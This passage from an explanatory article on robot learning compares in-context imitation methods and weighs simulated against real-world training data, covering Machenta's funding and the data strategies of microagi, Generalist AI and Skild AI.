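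None of the developers tested their system against MT3. A fair comparison would use the same robot, objects and demonstrations, and would disturb some of the attempts. Closed-loop control would probably be a major advantage in the disturbed attempts, judging by Ma and colleagues' tests of MT3. An in-context network would have less of an advantage when the object stays still and the recorded movement already works.

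### From replay to simulation

Johns and Vosylius have since based their company, Machenta, on in-context learning. Imperial announced Machenta's $40 million funding round on 27 October 2026 and called it the largest seed round ever raised by a UK robotics start-up, Dina reports. Creandum and Union Square Ventures led the round, and the company had 11 staff at the time.

According to Imperial, one Machenta model has learned to pack and tidy on different robots, including humanoids. In *UK Startup Bets $40 Million That It Can Train Robots ‘Instantly’*, Koetsier (2026) describes it as a large network that trains in simulation and then receives a single demonstration of a new task. Johns said it does not use a "single pixel of real-world data".

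The change of method fits the Imperial team's view that a single network needs a lot of data to do better than MT3, because simulation can supply that data without people having to record it. SynthICL, from Johns's university lab, shows that a network trained on simulated data can work on a real robot, although Machenta's model may be different.

Johns defends the approach by arguing that a robot can't practise everything in advance. In Imperial's announcement, he described intelligence as "how quickly you can learn to do something new". A factory that changes its products every few weeks, for example, would benefit more from a robot that can learn the next task in minutes than from one that has already learned many skills. Koetsier adds that companies can spend days or weeks collecting demonstrations for each task, while a simulator can produce more training data than people could collect.

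### The case for real-world data

Other companies are paying to record the real world. *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the start-up microagi raised $55 million in 2026 and that its data business pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working. These companies reason that language models could learn from text already on the internet, but robots have no comparable store of data, so someone has to create it.

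Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 kept improving on the company's measures of performance as it trained on more physical experience, and that it needed less data to learn new tasks. The company also credits this training for the model's ability to improvise. Its developers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan. The robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, although the developers had found no similar use of a dustpan in the training data.

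Real recordings capture details that simulators often leave out, such as how a zipper catches or a wallet bends. The simulated recordings used for Instant Policy and SynthICL contain no such physics, and both methods struggle with tasks that depend on it. Qian and colleagues think better simulation could overcome this, in part by adding physics. Machenta's success may depend on whether they are right.

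Skild AI rejects the choice between the two and calls relying on a single source of data "short-sighted". It rates simulation as easy to scale but low in diversity, and video filmed from a person's viewpoint as diverse and easy to scale but far from a robot's own experience. Recordings of people steering a robot are the closest to what the robot will do, but the hardest to collect in large numbers. Skild AI uses all three, and has far more money to do so than Machenta. It has raised nearly $1.7 billion, according to Wessling (2026) in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*.

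One of Instant Policy's experiments offers some support for mixing sources. When trained only on pseudo-demonstrations, Instant Policy averaged 64% on 12 tasks in a standard simulated test. Vosylius and Johns then added 20 demonstrations of each of 12 other tasks from the same test, 240 in all, and the average on the first 12 rose to 82%. This suggests that a small amount of data from the setting where the robot will work can help as much as a large amount of generic data. It doesn't prove that real recordings are necessary, because the setting was simulated.
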